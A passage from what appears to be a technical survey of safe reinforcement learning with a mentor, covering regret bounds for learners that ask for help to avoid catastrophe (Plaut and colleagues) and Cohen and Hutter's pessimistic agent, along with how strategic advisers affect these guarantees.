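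The objective is the product of the payoffs, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe altogether. A learner that is 99.9% safe in each round has a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds. Regret is the mentor's product minus the learner's, and the total, not just the average per round, has to go to zero as the number of rounds T grows.

Plaut and colleagues argue informally that the problem is hopeless without help, since any untried action could lead to disaster or paradise. They then prove that help is not enough if the mentor's policy could be anything. If a learner's number of queries grows more slowly than T, its regret approaches 1 in the worst case, where it almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

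The proof divides the possible situations into sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other slightly risky, and the learner can't use an answer about one section to learn about the rest. Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds and 1,000 queries. The learner has to guess in at least 9,000 sections. With the risks used in the proof, each wrong guess adds at most 0.005% to the chance of catastrophe, but the learner makes so many that its chance of surviving all million rounds is below one in 10,000.

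Two assumptions make the problem solvable. The first, *local generalization*, is that copying what the mentor did in a situation at distance d is at most L·d worse than doing what she would do here, for some constant L. The second is that she follows one fixed policy from a known class that is simple enough to learn. A finite Littlestone dimension is sufficient. If the situations come from distributions that aren't too concentrated, a finite *VC dimension* is sufficient too. (This is the largest number of situations in which the policies in the class can produce every combination of two actions.)

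The algorithm gives each policy a weight, much as randomised weighted majority does for experts, and asks the mentor for help at random moments to update the weights. It also asks whenever the mentor has never shown the proposed action in a similar situation. The weights make wrong actions rare, and this second rule for asking limits the harm each wrong action can do.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this approach to learners that also seek reward. The table gives the rates without constants or logarithms.

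| | Avoiding catastrophe (2024) | Avoiding catastrophe and earning reward (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Total regret for catastrophe | T^(−1/(2n+1)) | T^(−1/(2n+2)) |
| Total regret for reward | not covered | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |
| Number of queries | T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)) | T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) |

Regret for reward compares two separate runs from the same starting point, one by the learner and one by the mentor. If the learner falls into a trap, its regret therefore includes all the reward the mentor would have received outside it, much as in policy regret. The proof splits the regret into harm from reaching worse states than the mentor and harm from acting worse in those states. If the learner's total regret for catastrophe is δ, its chance of being in a worse state is at most about δ in each round, which adds up to at most about δT over T rounds.

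These rates are slow when a situation takes many numbers to describe. Under the 2025 formula, the learner would ask for help in about 3% of a million rounds if n = 1 and in 53% if n = 10. For n = 10, that share falls to 10% only after about 10²² rounds. The algorithm must also measure distances between situations perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which is still a major open problem.

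### A pessimist with a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that plans for the worst case, like the infra-Bayesian agent in the trap bandit, but has a mentor to try things for it. The agent takes the most probable models of the world until their combined posterior probability reaches β, say 95%, and chooses the policy whose lowest expected reward across those models is highest.

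Cohen and Hutter's agent defers to the mentor when every policy is worth zero in the worst case. It also samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor from its posterior, and defers if the mentor would get more reward in that world than the agent's own worst-case value plus a random margin. Cohen and Hutter prove, without giving rates, that the agent's policy eventually does at least as well as the mentor's and that the probability of deferring goes to zero.

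Their safety theorem concerns events that have never happened. For any event E that is not too hard to compute, the probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time by its own action is at most

(1 − β)/(c·w),

where w is the prior weight of the true environment. The number c is the relative weight of a fictional copy that behaves like the true environment until E happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards. Until E happens, the two fit the data equally well, so no evidence can lower the copy's weight relative to the truth. While the copy is among the models considered, any policy that would cause E immediately has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore does something else or defers.

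Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior uses the same kind of punishing hypothesis to keep an agent in a bad policy, whereas here it keeps the agent safe. The designer doesn't have to describe or even think of E. But if w is 1% and c is 0.1%, limiting the probability to 1% requires a β of 99.99999%. The theorem also applies to harmless and beneficial events, so a very pessimistic agent will leave most innovations to its mentor.

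### When the adviser models the learner

All these results allow the environment to react to what the learner has done, but they differ in how much the adviser may react. The table shows what each theorem permits.

| Guarantee | What the environment may react to | What the adviser may react to |
|---|---|---|
| Delegation: low regret | current state and action | current state |
| Asking about unfamiliar situations: no catastrophe | whole history | current situation |
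| Asking about unfamiliar situations: reward | current state and action | current state |
| Pessimist: reward as high as the mentor's | whole history | whole history, if her policy is in the agent's class |
| Pessimist: no unprecedented events | whole history | anything |

The last entry is an inference from the proof, which uses the prior weight of the true environment but no assumptions about the mentor. This makes the theorem the most robust of the five against strategic advice, but a malicious mentor can still bypass it because it doesn't cover her own actions when the agent defers to her. Once she has caused an event, it is no longer unprecedented and the agent may repeat it.

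A strategic adviser can harm a delegating learner in two ways. Suppose she secretly favours the indulgent opponent and cooperates every time the learner delegates. The learner wrongly concludes that the opponent is unforgiving and loses 0.4 per round from then on, but it stays out of traps. Her advice violates only the assumption that she sometimes acts optimally. If she instead defects on the learner's behalf against the unforgiving opponent, she violates the assumption that she never enters a trap, and a single defection is enough to ruin the game.

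The learner's requests may also change how an honest adviser answers. A supervising driver might take more care when the car asks than she would on her own. If she always gives the same answer in the same situation, Plaut and colleagues' theorems still apply, with her answers as the benchmark. But if she loses practice as requests become rarer, her answers change over time and no fixed policy describes them. One step of the 2025 proof allows for this. If a learner asks at random, k times on average in T rounds, its regret is at most T/k times the bound for k rounds with an answer in every round. But that regret is relative to the best fixed policy. If even that policy disagrees with the driver in 1% of rounds, the learner's mistakes may grow in proportion to T, and the proof no longer shows that the total risk vanishes.

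Cohen and Hutter allow a mentor who changes with experience, provided that the agent's class of mentor policies includes hers. This brings back the grain of truth problem, because a class the agent can compute with is unlikely to include the policy of a mentor who predicts the agent by running its program.

The mentor may also not understand every situation the learner gets into. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if an application has no mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid that application altogether. Cohen and Hutter write that a mentor may fail to recognise a dangerous plan even if she would never stumble into the danger herself. This is a reason to let her act, not just approve the learner's proposals.

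Kosoy's learner requires the most knowledge from its adviser, because it can repeatedly choose actions that she takes only rarely. With ε = 0.1, ten such actions in a row can lead to a state that she would reach on her own about once in 10 billion attempts, yet the theorem assumes that she acts safely there too. In the 2025 setting, the learner's states stay close to the mentor's own as T grows, so she seldom has to advise in unfamiliar states. This setting seems better when the adviser's experience is limited, but it guarantees only that the learner will do about as well as she would.
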